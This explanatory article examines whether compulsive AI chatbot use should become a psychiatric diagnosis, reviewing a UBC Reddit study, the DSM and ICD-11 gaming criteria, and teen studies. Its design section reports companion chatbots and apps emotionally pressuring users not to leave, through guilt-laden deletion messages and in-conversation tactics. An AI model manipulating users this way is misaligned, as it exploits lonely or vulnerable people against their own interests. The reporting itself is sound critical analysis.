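# Should addiction to AI chatbots be recognised as a mental illness?

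## What was reported in May 2026 and how a mental disorder is defined

AI chatbot addiction is a proposed condition in which a person cannot control their use of an AI chatbot and continues despite harm. The chatbot may be a general assistant such as ChatGPT, or a companion chatbot such as Replika or Character.AI, which many people use as a friend, partner or fictional character. Researchers who think the condition is real class it as a behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than a substance. It is not an official diagnosis. The two main catalogues of mental disorders, one from the American Psychiatric Association and one from the World Health Organization (WHO), do not include it, and the closest entry in either concerns video games.

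In early May 2026, Mail Online, the website of the British newspaper the *Daily Mail*, ran the headline "Health experts call for AI addiction to be classed as a mental illness". The headline combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that some people cannot control their chatbot use and are harmed by it. The second is that psychiatry should make this pattern a separate diagnosis with its own name and code. A psychiatrist can accept the first claim and still reject the second, for instance if they think depression or loneliness already explains most of the cases.

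### From a press release to a headline

The story began on 27 April 2026, when the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver published a press release, UBC Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). It publicised *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a paper in which Shen, Huang and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. The team presented it at a large computing conference on how people use technology. In the release, Karen Shen, the first author, called the paper "the first to make a strong case for AI addiction". Dongwook Yoon, the senior author, called such addiction "a growing problem causing many harms" and complained that some researchers deny it is a real issue. The university's press office added that AI addiction is "not yet a clinical diagnosis".

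Neither Shen nor Yoon asks for one there. They want chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, and they want the public to understand the technology better. The paper's recommendations are for companies and interface designers, who should watch for users whose hours are escalating, label human-like features and give up manipulative design. On diagnosis, Shen and colleagues hope only to "inform future approaches for prevention, diagnosis, and intervention". In their introduction, they acknowledge the danger of overpathologising, which means treating ordinary or merely intense behaviour as an illness, and then warn that "letting real problems go undiagnosed" harms people. That warning is far from a request to the people who write psychiatric manuals, though a journalist could present it as one.

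Unilad, a British news and entertainment site, also published a version of the story, and Practice Business, a magazine for managers of doctors' surgeries, then ran an edited copy, *AI Addiction*. It says health experts "are raising concerns" about a behavioural addiction that "could warrant clinical recognition", which is milder than the Mail's wording. It still refers to experts in the plural but names only "Dr Dongwook Yoo", a misspelling of Yoon, who is an associate professor of computer science. No named person, in medicine or outside it, calls for a new diagnosis in this version, the press release or the paper.

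Reporters who stayed closer to the research did not find such a call either. In May, Shen told the Canadian broadcaster CTV News that users' symptoms resembled those of established behavioural addictions (*He was lonely after his marriage ended*, 2026). Shen held developers, lawmakers and users responsible, and hoped for "more research and attention". Petrova (2026) covered the study for the psychology news site PsyPost on 10 June, in *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, and suggested that clinical experts could now test its categories. Neuroscience News reprinted the university's text with the sentence about diagnosis intact. The team's argument that an addiction exists was most likely turned into a call from experts to recognise an illness as the story was rewritten.

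The label "health experts" does not fit the team well. Shen is a doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering. The three people who sorted the Reddit entries had backgrounds in computer science, one with some additional training in microbiology and immunology, and Shen and colleagues themselves propose follow-up work with experts. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and computing researchers are well placed to notice how an interface affects its users. But deciding whether someone's distress amounts to a disorder is a clinical judgement. Clinicians normally make it with the patient in the room, where they can ask follow-up questions that a forum post doesn't allow.

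### What makes a condition a mental disorder

The American catalogue is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. In a reference entry of the same name, Salfi, Taylor and Chisolm explain that the manual is meant to give clinicians and researchers objective, reliable criteria for telling disorders apart, so that they mean the same thing when they name a disorder. The fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013. The current version, DSM-5-TR, is a March 2022 revision with selected changes to criteria, codes and text.

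The WHO's *International Classification of Diseases*, whose current edition is ICD-11, covers all of medicine, including injuries. When ICD-11 was still a draft, the World Economic Forum (2018) explained that governments use the classification to share health information across borders and to make decisions based on that information. The draft already included gaming disorder, but gave no advice on preventing or treating it. Adding a diagnosis to a classification names a condition, sets its boundaries and gives it a code, but does not provide a treatment.

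The Open University's teaching material reproduces the American Psychiatric Association's definition of a mental disorder from DSM-5. It defines a disorder as a syndrome, a set of signs that occur together, involving a "clinically significant disturbance" in a person's thinking, behaviour or control of emotion. The disturbance must reflect a dysfunction in the underlying psychological, biological or developmental processes. According to the Association, disorders usually bring significant distress, or disability in social life, work or other important activities. The definition excludes an expectable response to a common stressor or loss, such as grief after a death. It also excludes behaviour that merely goes against social norms, unless a dysfunction in the person causes it.

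Distress is much easier to identify under this definition than dysfunction. One of the Reddit users in the UBC study reported chest pain when doing anything other than chatting with the AI. A psychology textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges explains dysfunction using the idea of "harmful dysfunction", in which a disorder arises when an internal mechanism fails to perform its natural function. In a person who cannot leave a chatbot alone, that mechanism could reasonably be the ability to stop an activity once its harms outweigh its rewards. But a lonely person who keeps returning to the only source of kind words within reach may have no broken mechanism. That person may be doing what most people would do in a bad situation, which brings the case close to the exclusion for expectable responses.

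Character.AI tells users who try to delete their account that they will lose "the love that we shared". If a company discourages people from leaving in this way, a failed attempt to quit is weaker evidence that something is wrong with the person, but it is still some evidence. Manufacturers also design slot machines to keep people playing, yet the American Psychiatric Association recognises gambling disorder.

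*What is a mental/psychiatric disorder?* (2010), an editorial on how the definition should change for DSM-5, quotes a passage from the previous edition in which the Association considered several ways to define a mental disorder, including disability, disadvantage, irrationality and statistical deviation. The Association judged each a useful indicator but none equivalent to the concept. A romance with a chatbot is uncommon, and many people find it irrational, but neither fact alone makes it a disorder.

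Clinicians can ask about chatbot use before there is an official answer. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), a magazine for psychiatrists, urges them to do so whenever a patient develops new symptoms or old symptoms get worse. It also acknowledges that no guidance exists on treating people whose compulsive chatbot use causes distress or disability, and suggests the treatment of other behavioural addictions as a possible guide.

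### Three sets of criteria

The general definition describes what a disorder is, but a clinician or researcher needs a list of signs to decide whether a particular person has an addiction. Three such lists are relevant to chatbots.

Shen and colleagues used the components model of the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which has six signs:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
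- Tolerance: the person needs more of the activity to get the same effect.
- Mood modification: the person uses the activity to change how they feel.
- Conflict: the activity interferes with work, relationships or other parts of life.
- Withdrawal: the person feels distress when the activity stops or is unavailable.
- Relapse: the person tries to cut down and goes back.

Griffiths reserves the word addiction for behaviour that has all six.

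The two other lists concern video games. The American Psychiatric Association includes "internet gaming disorder" in DSM-5-TR, but in the section for conditions that need further research, alongside caffeine use disorder. A person must meet at least five of nine criteria within 12 months. The gaming must also cause significant problems in functioning, according to the summary of the criteria in *Bio-psychosocial factors of children and adolescents with internet gaming disorder*. The WHO, by contrast, made gaming disorder a full diagnosis in ICD-11. All three of its features must be present, typically over 12 months, together with marked distress or significant impairment.

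| Sign | Components model | Internet gaming disorder (DSM-5-TR) | Gaming disorder (ICD-11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity takes over | Salience | Preoccupation; loss of other interests | Increasing priority over interests and daily activities |
| A growing need for more | Tolerance | Tolerance | – |
| Distress without it | Withdrawal | Withdrawal symptoms | – |
| Use to change mood | Mood modification | Escapism | – |
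| Failure to cut down | Relapse | Loss of control | Impaired control |
| Harm to the rest of life | Conflict | Functional loss | Marked distress or significant impairment, on top of the three features |
| Carrying on despite harm | – | Continued excessive use despite known problems | Continuation despite negative consequences |
| Hiding the extent of it | – | Deception of others | – |
| Rule | All six | Five of nine within 12 months | All three, typically over 12 months |

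The WHO's list is the shortest. It leaves out tolerance, withdrawal and mood change, which come from the study of drugs, where they have a fairly clear physical meaning. In an activity, they are harder to tell from enthusiasm. A keen reader, for example, may pick up a novel to forget a bad day and feel flat when it ends. The WHO's three features concern lost control, displaced activities and damage, which are harder to confuse with a hobby.

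The gaming criteria apply to games. Using them for chatbots means replacing "gaming" with "chatbot use", a change that neither organisation has approved.

### One invented user, three verdicts

Hanna, an invented example, is a 27-year-old paralegal. For fourteen months she has spent three hours every evening with a companion chatbot, writing a long seafaring romance in which it plays a ship's captain. That time has not increased. She plots the next chapter during meetings and opens the app to forget a bad day. She gave up her choir to make room for it, and she tells her sister that she spends her evenings reading. Before a court deadline she stayed off the app for a week, though she was irritable and low throughout. Her work is good and she sleeps well.

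On the DSM list, with "chatbot" in place of "game", Hanna meets five criteria, which is enough for a diagnosis: preoccupation, escapism, loss of other interests, deception and withdrawal. A careful clinician might still refuse the label, since the criteria presuppose significant problems in functioning and her life is in working order, but anyone who simply counts ticks on a questionnaire will class her as addicted. Under Griffiths's model she is not addicted, because she shows no tolerance and has never relapsed. She does show salience, mood modification and withdrawal, and also conflict, if losing the choir and lying to her sister count. She does not come close to meeting the ICD-11 definition. The story has taken priority over the choir, but she can stop when she needs to, and no serious harm has followed.

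Now suppose that after another year, Hanna's three hours begin at midnight. She has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it within days. She comes in to work late and keeps using the app despite a written warning from her employer. She now has all three ICD-11 features and the impairment. She also meets eight of the nine DSM criteria, all except tolerance, because her use has not risen above three hours. Without tolerance, she still falls short of addiction under a strict reading of the components model, even though her job is at risk.

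That result is hard to defend, and it helps explain why researchers want to loosen the idea of tolerance. Shen and colleagues did not observe tolerance in the traditional sense of needing ever more time. They suggest that with chatbots it may appear as wider use, with more conversations at once, more kinds of task and more kinds of emotional support. By that definition, Hanna would show tolerance once she opened a second and a third storyline. The problem is that many people who have merely found new uses for a useful tool might also qualify. The magazine for surgery managers still uses the traditional sense, listing "increasing time spent using AI tools" as the sign of tolerance.

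A survey using the DSM criteria and a clinic using ICD-11 can therefore find very different numbers of addicts among the same hundred people, even if neither has made a mistake.

### Heavy use, problematic use, emotional dependence and addiction

In public argument, people often treat these four as one thing. Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses a chatbot. A programmer may spend eight hours a day with one because the job requires it, and the hours alone are not evidence of harm. Marco Jansen, one of the users who wrote to CTV News, turns to a chatbot almost every day, credits it with many improvements in his life, and encourages it to challenge his ideas.

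Problematic use is use accompanied by distress or by functional impairment, which means serious harm to work, study, relationships, health or self-care. The term leaves open whether addiction is the cause. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay and then fails the exam has a problem with chatbots, but may well feel no craving. Researchers already use the word this way for the internet as a whole. *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (The Irish Times, November 2026) applies it to impulsive and compulsive behaviour as varied as pornography use, online shopping and "cyberchondria", which is anxious, repeated searching for health information. This breadth helps in counting harm early, before anyone agrees on a mechanism, but is less useful for choosing a treatment, because the people the term covers may have little in common.

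Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or closeness, and it may or may not do harm. Doug Kitchen, a 65-year-old solar farm operator in a small Alberta town, told CTV News that he found a chatbot in 2024, after his marriage had ended and he had no friends or family around him. He increasingly used it as a counsellor. He believes he would probably have taken his own life without it, and he calls it his best friend. He also says he is likely addicted and does not mind. Yet he describes no failed attempt to stop and no damage to his work or health, and he plans to keep using chatbots indefinitely. Based on what he told the broadcaster, emotional dependence describes his case better than addiction does. The dependence could still be harming him if the chatbot makes it easier not to look for human company, and a single interview cannot rule that out. People call themselves "addicted"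 to things they love as well as things they cannot stop using, so a researcher who searches a forum for the word will find both.

Addiction, in the sense that could support a diagnosis, is narrower than any of these. It requires that the person has lost control of their use and continues despite harm, as Hanna does by the end of her story. It often overlaps with emotional dependence but does not have to. Someone who stays up until four every morning asking ChatGPT factual questions, and who has tried and failed to stop, may feel no affection for it.

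## The Reddit study behind the news

All the evidence in the UBC paper comes from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits, where most people use pseudonyms. Shen and colleagues considered addictive chatbot use new and relatively rare, and expected people to discuss it more frankly there than on a site such as X. The way they chose the posts limits what we can conclude from their figures.

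### From a Google search to 334 entries

The team searched Google for Reddit pages containing "AI", "chatbot" and "addiction", and looked at roughly the first thirty results. They added words that recurred in relevant posts to their search terms: "LLM" (large language model, the technology behind chatbots), "hooked", "dependence", "obsession" and "reliance". Two rounds of searching produced 15 subreddits about AI, addiction or general advice. The team dropped one because it had so few relevant posts, leaving 14.

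Within each subreddit, a program ranked posts by how closely their meaning matched a query, which was "addiction" for the AI forums. The lead investigator read the top hundred from each forum and kept the relevant ones, and the team then added up to three of the most popular comments under each. The resulting 794 entries, counting both posts and comments, run from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the end of April 2025. CTV News' *AI chatbot addiction a rising worry among researchers* refers to "more than 300 Reddit users", but the team counted entries, and one person can write several.

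Three coders then labelled the entries with themes from a shared list. They drew up the list together on a first batch of 50, labelled another 85 separately, and compared results using Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They scored .69. They disagreed mostly about entries that discussed chatbot addiction in general, without the writer claiming to have it. The coders therefore restricted the study to self-reports, tried again on 78 new entries and scored .78. They then divided the remaining 581 between them. Of the 794 entries, 334 counted as self-reports.

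An agreement score of .78 is respectable for this kind of work, but the coders reached it partly by excluding the hardest cases. It measures only how consistently three people with the same list read the posts. A psychiatrist might have read them differently, and no clinician assessed any of the writers.

The design is also somewhat circular. During the search, Shen and colleagues counted a page as relevant only if it discussed chatbot use in a way consistent with Griffiths's account of behavioural addiction, and the coders then used the same account to label symptoms. Part of the match they found between users' symptoms and the components of addiction was therefore built into the search. The rest was not, since many of the writers called themselves addicted without mentioning a failed attempt to quit or any damage to their lives.

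The figures cannot show how common the problem is, because they come from people who already say they are addicted. The study also had no comparison group of contented users, and without one it is impossible to tell what causes the problem.

### The genie and the three types

Shen and colleagues use the name "AI Genie" for what they see as the common mechanism: chatbots let users get "exactly anything" they want with "minimal effort". A chatbot offers practically unlimited topics, characters and conversations, and users can shape its replies to their taste just by typing a request. One writer thought constantly about how to continue the countless stories they had begun, and others could not resist trying one more prompt.

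The team sorted the entries into three types of addiction according to what the person used the chatbot for. The numbers in the table are counts of entries. An entry could mention several design features or circumstances, and many mentioned none.

| | Escapist roleplay | Pseudosocial companion | Epistemic rabbit hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 125 | 86 | 13 |
| What the person does | Lives in fictional worlds built with the chatbot | Treats the chatbot as a friend, partner or relative | Asks open-ended questions compulsively |
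| Main attractions | Contact with admired characters or celebrities (30); escapism (22) | Intimate relationship (33); escapism (7); free therapy (5) | Seeking information (6) |
| Design features most often mentioned | Customisation (22); limitlessness (17) | Agreeableness (13); emotional manipulation (11) | Limitlessness (5); availability (3) |
| Personal circumstances most often mentioned | Maladaptive daydreaming (22); mental health problems (12) | Loneliness (23); mental health problems (14) | Almost none reported |

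In a typical roleplay entry, someone attached to a television character called Tom discovered Character.AI through chatbots imitating him and soon gave all their time to stories about him. (The team reworded every entry to protect the writer's privacy, so its quotations are close paraphrases.) Twenty-two of the roleplay entries mention maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so excessive that it interferes with daily life. One writer had struggled with it for a long time before Character.AI made it "far more intense". A clinician would want to know whether such a person has a new disorder or an existing one that the chatbot has intensified.

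In the companion entries, people describe lacking affection. One had moved away, lost touch with others and gone for years without a kind conversation before feeling loved by a chatbot. Another liked that a chatbot cannot be hurt, because there was no risk of disappointing it or saying the wrong thing. Loneliness appears in 23 of the 86 entries. That count alone doesn't show that loneliness leads to addiction, because about a quarter of all companion-chatbot users might mention loneliness when writing about their lives.

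Only 13 entries belong to the third type, and nine of those report any symptom. One writer blamed AI search for brain fog and a ruined attention span, and found it more damaging than years of gaming or browsing. The writer had tried to stop, but the urge to look things up got in the way. Shen and colleagues nonetheless record no relapse in any entry of this type. This type is the closest to ordinary use of an assistant such as ChatGPT, so a mistaken diagnosis here could affect the most people, but the study has the least evidence about it.

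The three types add up to 224 entries, so 110 of the 334 have no type. Shen and colleagues' statement that most cases are escapist roleplay is true of the entries they could classify, and a different choice of forums might have changed how the types ranked. Roleplay and companionship also overlap. Hanna, the paralegal with the sea captain, could fall under either heading. The coders would call her an escapist roleplayer if her post was mostly about plot, or count her as having a pseudosocial companion if it was mostly about missing the captain.

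To check the typology, the team used correspondence analysis, a statistical method that maps categories close together if they tend to occur in the same entries. The coders first discussed which links they expected from their reading, then looked at the maps and reported the patterns that matched their expectations. This shows that the coders' impressions fit their own labels. Repeating the analysis on new posts labelled by other people would be a much stronger test.

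Sexual or romantic roleplay appeared in 23 entries, about 7 per cent. Shen and colleagues did not make it a fourth type because they see it as one use of a chatbot rather than a distinct way of relating to one. It also was not strongly tied to any of the three types. Some of these writers already had trouble with pornography, so it is again unclear what the chatbot added.

The "minimal effort" part of the genie idea is the least convincing. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers, and many of the writers were putting in a lot of effort. They reminded forgetful characters of their shared history and copied old conversations into new accounts. One built a replacement for the whole platform because they couldn't bear to wait for it to come back. In the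 UBC data, too, one person spent a lot of time learning how to get round ChatGPT's restrictions on sexual content. Starting a conversation takes almost no effort, which may explain how people get drawn in, but attachment to a particular character seems a better explanation for why some of them go to such trouble to stay.

### Design features and the deletion message

A year before the Reddit study, Shen and Yoon had published a short paper on what they called the "dark addiction patterns" of chatbot interfaces. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into acting against their own interests. They proposed four:

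- Unpredictable replies, which they compared to the uncertain rewards of a slot machine.
- Replies that appear at once and unfold on the screen word by word.
- Notifications that call the user back.
- Empathetic and agreeable answers.

They could check whether users mentioned these features in the Reddit entries. Agreeableness came up in 18 of the entries that had a type, and instant feedback in four. The final list of design features included neither notifications nor unpredictability, though the writer with the ruined attention span blamed the unmatched variety of new responses. Users may not notice what keeps them hooked, just as few gamblers would mention a slot machine's payout schedule.

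The most common complaints were about customisation (32 entries) and limitlessness (27), which are also what people like about chatbots. A company could not remove these features without removing most of the product. This makes it harder to blame manipulative design, because a story that never has to end may keep someone up all night even if nobody tried to trick them.

The message that Character.AI shows to people deleting their accounts is a much clearer case. The company asks "you sure about this?" and warns them that they will lose everything, including ordinary data such as characters, chats and likes, but also "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". One Reddit user called the message "weirdly manipulative" and objected to the word "we", saying that the company knew its app was addictive and that children would reconsider at the last moment. In fifteen of the entries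 with a type, users complain of this general kind of emotional manipulation.

Other apps besides Character.AI do this. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app called Cute AI that begs users to stay and offers them two buttons, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Chatbots can also apply the same pressure in conversation. In research covered by the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found at least one manipulation tactic in more than 37 per cent of conversations in which users said they were leaving. The companies they studied included Chai and Replika, which have millions of active users. The abstract in the Social Science Research Council's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* attributes such risks to both the underlying models and the interfaces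 built around them, so rewriting a pop-up would address only part of the problem.

These findings show that companies, or their products, pressure people who want to leave, but not that the pressure works on the people who call themselves addicted, who might have stayed anyway.

The UBC researchers suggest, among other remedies, reminding users that the chatbot is not human, but this fits their own data poorly. In UBC's press release, Shen says that "some users don't know that AI chatbots are not real". That may be true, but one of the writers in the study says "the hardest part is knowing it isn't real", and carried on anyway. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi also found posts by users who knew the companion was artificial but still felt guilt, obligation and grief. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Reminders would probably do little for these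 users.

### The symptoms, and what the percentages are percentages of

Of the 334 entries, 197 mention at least one symptom. Shen and colleagues calculate their percentages from those 197. The last column of this table shows the percentages out of all 334.

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 with any symptom | Share of all 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55% | 33% |
| Conflict | 63 | 32% | 19% |
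| Trouble managing emotions | 47 | 24% | 14% |
| Relapse | 45 | 23% | 13% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% | 11% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% | 8% |
| Cognitive change, such as brain fog | 24 | 12% | 7% |
| Personality change | 6 | 3% | 2% |
| Dreams of relapsing | 2 | 1% | 1% |

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of base. Conflict, here meaning that chatbot use interferes with other tasks and impairs normal functioning, appears in 63 entries, which is 32 per cent of 197 but 19 per cent of 334. Withdrawal appears in 38, or 19 per cent of the smaller group and 11 per cent of the larger. Readers will probably take "32 per cent" as the share of self-described addicts whose lives have suffered, but the right figure for that is 19 per cent.

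The lower figure of 63 entries is a minimum for this set of posts, because people posting on Reddit may not mention every symptom a questionnaire would ask about. Someone who writes two lines asking how to quit may have lost a job over their chatbot use and not said so. However, 137 entries, or 41 per cent, come from people who describe their use as addictive but report no symptom that the coders could identify, so the word "addicted" is poor evidence by itself.

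Salience was the most common symptom and appeared in most of the common combinations, so the team suggested that it may bring on the others. It is also the easiest to confuse with enthusiasm, since people in love or writing novels are preoccupied too. Conflict and relapse matter more for a diagnosis because they involve harm and loss of control.

Some of the entries describe both in detail. One person started using Character.AI to escape the isolation of a stressful job. Their sleep schedule is now "non-existent", and they have gradually stopped reading and writing, which they used to enjoy. They have deleted the app several times and reinstalled it when the urge returned, feeling guilty after each relapse. They promise themselves they will stop for the night, then find that hours have passed. Another person talked to chatbots until the early morning, a few hours before work, gave up writing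 fan fiction, put off dating and was too ashamed to tell anyone.

The first of these accounts seems to contain all three features of gaming disorder as the ICD-11 defines it, with chatbots in place of games: impaired control, other activities pushed aside, and continued use despite the consequences. A clinician would still need to know how long this has gone on, whether the person is depressed, whether the sleeplessness began before the chatbot use, and whether an employer or a friend could confirm that anything has suffered. A forum post cannot establish these things. Critics of the whole idea had argued that researchers lacked evidence of negative consequences or functional impairment in heavy chatbot users, but Shen and colleagues found dozens of people reporting such harm unprompted. Their accounts are unverified, but it would be strange if all of them were wrong about their own sleep,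 schoolwork and failed attempts to quit.

### The same signs in teenagers' posts

A team led from Drexel University in Philadelphia presented a similar study at the same conference, a year after releasing it as a preprint. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) covers posts from a single forum, the Character.AI subreddit, which has over 2.5 million members. The team searched posts from January 2023 to early April 2025 for words such as "addict", "obsess", "quit" and "unhealthy". A language model then picked out posts by writers who appeared to be between 13 and 17, and the researchers removed irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 318 posts from 291 accounts.

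The researchers avoid calling the teenagers addicts and prefer the term "overreliance", but they too sorted the posts using Griffiths's six components of addiction. In 60 posts (19 per cent) the writer was frustrated at being unable to stop, and in 40 (13 per cent) the chatbot came before everything else. One teenager had skipped classes to use it, and another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week.

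This is partly a replication, because a second group of researchers found the same kinds of complaint. But the two sets of posts may overlap, since both teams were reading Reddit over nearly the same period and many of the UBC entries concern Character.AI. The relapse counts are also hard to compare, because the teams defined relapse differently. Namvarpour and colleagues found it in 15 posts, about 5 per cent, against 13 per cent of the UBC entries. They counted only people who had quit and come back, and classed the frustrated teenagers who could not stop as cases of conflict. The UBC team defined relapse as being unable to cut down, which would have included many of those 60 posts.

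Withdrawal is an even looser category. Most of its posts (22) come from teenagers upset by changes to the site, such as new filters or deleted characters. Some were clearly distressed, and one could not sleep for fear that "my lover might be gone by morning". But customers also complain when a company spoils a product they like. Only five posts describe thinking about the chatbots after quitting, which is closer to what withdrawal means in other addictions. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the posts to an addiction model may have oversimplified the emotions involved.

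The 2026 follow-up has far more posts but the same basic weakness. The largest group, 1,730 of the 3,930 posts, concerns the moral, social and academic harms of dependence. One student kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. Another did well in several hard classes but didn't enjoy it because they were busy thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. The count doesn't show how common these problems are among teenagers in general, because the search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, or overuse with recovery. The ages are also uncertain, because a language model inferred them from the text.

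### Can tolerance mean broader use?

Shen and colleagues found no tolerance in the usual sense, so none of the 334 entries shows all six signs that Griffiths requires for an addiction.

They offer two explanations. Something outside the person, such as parents or a poor internet connection, may stop use from rising. Or tolerance may appear as broader use. The second explanation draws on a 2017 study by Daniel King and colleagues, who found that gamers rarely described tolerance as needing more time. The gamers talked instead about wanting new rewards, items or story outcomes to feel satisfied or immersed.

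The comparison with gamers helps only if it keeps the last part, because tolerance means that the old amount has stopped working. Suppose one user starts a fourth storyline because the first three now bore her within minutes and she feels flat until she finds something stronger. Another asks a chatbot for recipes, then for help with a tax form, then for a holiday plan. Both have broadened their use, but only the first shows anything like tolerance. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask why each person added new uses and whether the old ones still satisfy them. Shen and colleagues report neither, and they don't count the people whose use had broadened. Their closest figure is for the feature that allows several chats at once, which only seven of the entries with a type mention as a problem.

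It is also unclear whether the usual kind of tolerance was missing. The UBC team notes that some users mentioned spending more time, and the person who talked to chatbots until the early morning says it started "very innocently" about a year before. Namvarpour and colleagues labelled 13 posts with stories like this "started out innocent" and counted them as tolerance. Another five posts simply reported increased use. The two teams read similar stories but differed on what counted as tolerance.

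A broader definition of tolerance would make it easier to find all six components, but it would mean changing the criteria after the data had failed to meet them. It would be simpler to drop tolerance from the requirements, as the WHO did for gaming.

### What helped people stop

In 79 of the UBC entries, users said whether an attempt to cut down had worked. The most common approach was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account. Of the 28 people who rated it, 13 found it helpful and 15 did not. Roleplayers had more success with substitutes. They drew, played games, wrote their stories themselves or roleplayed with other people, and they found the substitute helpful in 18 of the 19 entries with a rating.

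For the companion type, making real connections had the best results. All four people in this group who tried it said it helped, while all three roleplayers who tried it said it did not. If those seven answers had been distributed at random between the two groups, they would split this way about once in 35 times. That is suggestive, but the team compared several strategies across three types, and with so many comparisons one or two will look striking by chance. The cause may also run the other way, since a person whose attachment is already fading will find it easier to ring old friends. Shen and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. Petrova's PsyPost article is too confident in saying that hobbies "proved highly effective" for roleplayers.

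The teenagers' posts give some support to the idea that company helps. In 18 of them, the writer used the chatbot less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with other things, often without deciding to quit. One stopped feeling the urge after spending more time with friends, and another saw no reason to roleplay with a bot after getting a boyfriend. In another 17, the writer left because new filters had made the chatbot dull.

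These recoveries matter for diagnosis because a compulsion that disappears when someone finds company may have been an understandable response to loneliness. The person may have needed friends more than treatment for addiction. This explanation fits less well for the user who turned to Character.AI during a stressful job. They left the job, which had set off much of the problem, but said "the addiction stayed with me".

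## Arguments for and against calling heavy chatbot use an addiction

Researchers were arguing over the word "addiction" well before the Reddit study reached the news. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, traces the idea of addiction to these chatbots back to a 2024 article. In February 2025, three researchers argued that ChatGPT has features that could make people addicted to it. About a month later, three others responded to the growing literature, arguing that people are not becoming "AIholic".

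### Why a chatbot might be addictive

People can come to depend on an activity because it feels good (positive reinforcement) or because it makes something bad go away (negative reinforcement), and a chatbot can do both at once. A student stuck on an essay at midnight asks for help, and within seconds has a usable paragraph and feels less panicky. Relief may create the stronger dependence, because someone can stop enjoying an activity and still need it to get through the evening. *When the market asks no price* describes an experiment in which 23.4 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

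In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) describe how personal ChatGPT's answers feel. It responds politely to every question, however trivial or embarrassing. It can refer back to earlier conversations, so users feel it knows them. It also helps people do things well, which is satisfying in itself, and adjusts to their level, so they can become absorbed and lose track of time.

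Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that people who weigh ChatGPT against human friendship may drift towards the chatbot. A friendship takes time and effort and sometimes disappoints, while ChatGPT is always available, takes almost no effort and is unlikely to reject anyone. They stress that relying on it for companionship does not inherently lead to addiction. They worry about people who use it to meet needs that other people could meet, and who then have fewer chances to practise being with others.

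They also describe how dependence can develop through work. An employee finishes tasks faster with ChatGPT, feels pleased, takes on more, and then needs ChatGPT to keep up. If the service goes down, the employee feels anxious about falling behind. Perfectionists may keep asking for one more version in case it is better. Someone who lets the chatbot settle small choices can lose confidence in their own judgement and hand over larger ones. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a 2026 review, gives some support to this account. It reports that believing a chatbot is useful for productivity predicts dependence more strongly than emotional needs do.

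It is doubtful that being anxious and unable to work without ChatGPT is a sign of addiction. A surveyor whose laptop breaks the day before a deadline is also anxious and unable to work, but nobody would say she was in withdrawal. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, comparing ChatGPT with satellite navigation, which people also rely on but can replace with a map. They reply that ChatGPT differs because it is personal and offers emotional validation. But if that is the difference, the addiction comes from people's emotional use of the chatbot, and depending on it for work is ordinary reliance on a tool, except perhaps in people who already work compulsively.

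Heavy chatbot use also resembles known addictions only in part. Shen and Yoon likened a chatbot's unpredictable replies to a slot machine, whereas Yankouskaya and colleagues think its predictability is part of the attraction. Vasiliu contrasts the uncertain feedback of social media with the guaranteed, immediate replies of a chatbot. Both descriptions can be true, because a user can be sure of getting an answer without knowing how good it will be. However, they suggest different remedies. If uncertainty keeps people using a chatbot, a company could make its replies more uniform, but that might make things worse if people return for reliable comfort. Vasiliu also points out that video games hook people with achievement, competition and mastery, while chatbots offer connection and validation.

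Yankouskaya and colleagues use "addiction" for a tendency towards dependent behaviour "rather than concentrating on formal diagnostic criteria", and leave it to future research to test Griffiths's six signs. They say that fears about addictive AI "lack sufficient evidence" but deserve investigation. Their paper therefore gives reasons to expect that some people will lose control of their use, without showing that anyone has. A plausible mechanism is not enough to establish addiction, since dogs also offer prompt, affectionate and uncritical company and are not usually considered addictive.

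On the other hand, chatbot use could be an addiction for some people even though most have no trouble with it. According to the commentary in Psychiatric Times, many people take drugs for recreation without becoming addicted, while drugs destroy the lives of others.

### Proposals for a new disorder

Garcia (2024), in *Addressing the Mental Health Implications of ChatGPT Dependency*, discusses "ChatGPT-Dependency Disorder", a proposed term for depending excessively on ChatGPT for social interaction, decisions and emotional support. Garcia counts the disorder among the "speculative concerns" about AI and uses it to argue for policy.

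"Generative AI addiction" is a broader label. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, reports a definition that requires a person to be excessively attached to AI systems and to find it hard to stop using them. Other work in the review describes a feeling of "incompleteness" when users cannot reach the AI, or defines emotional dependence partly by the increasing time people spend with it.

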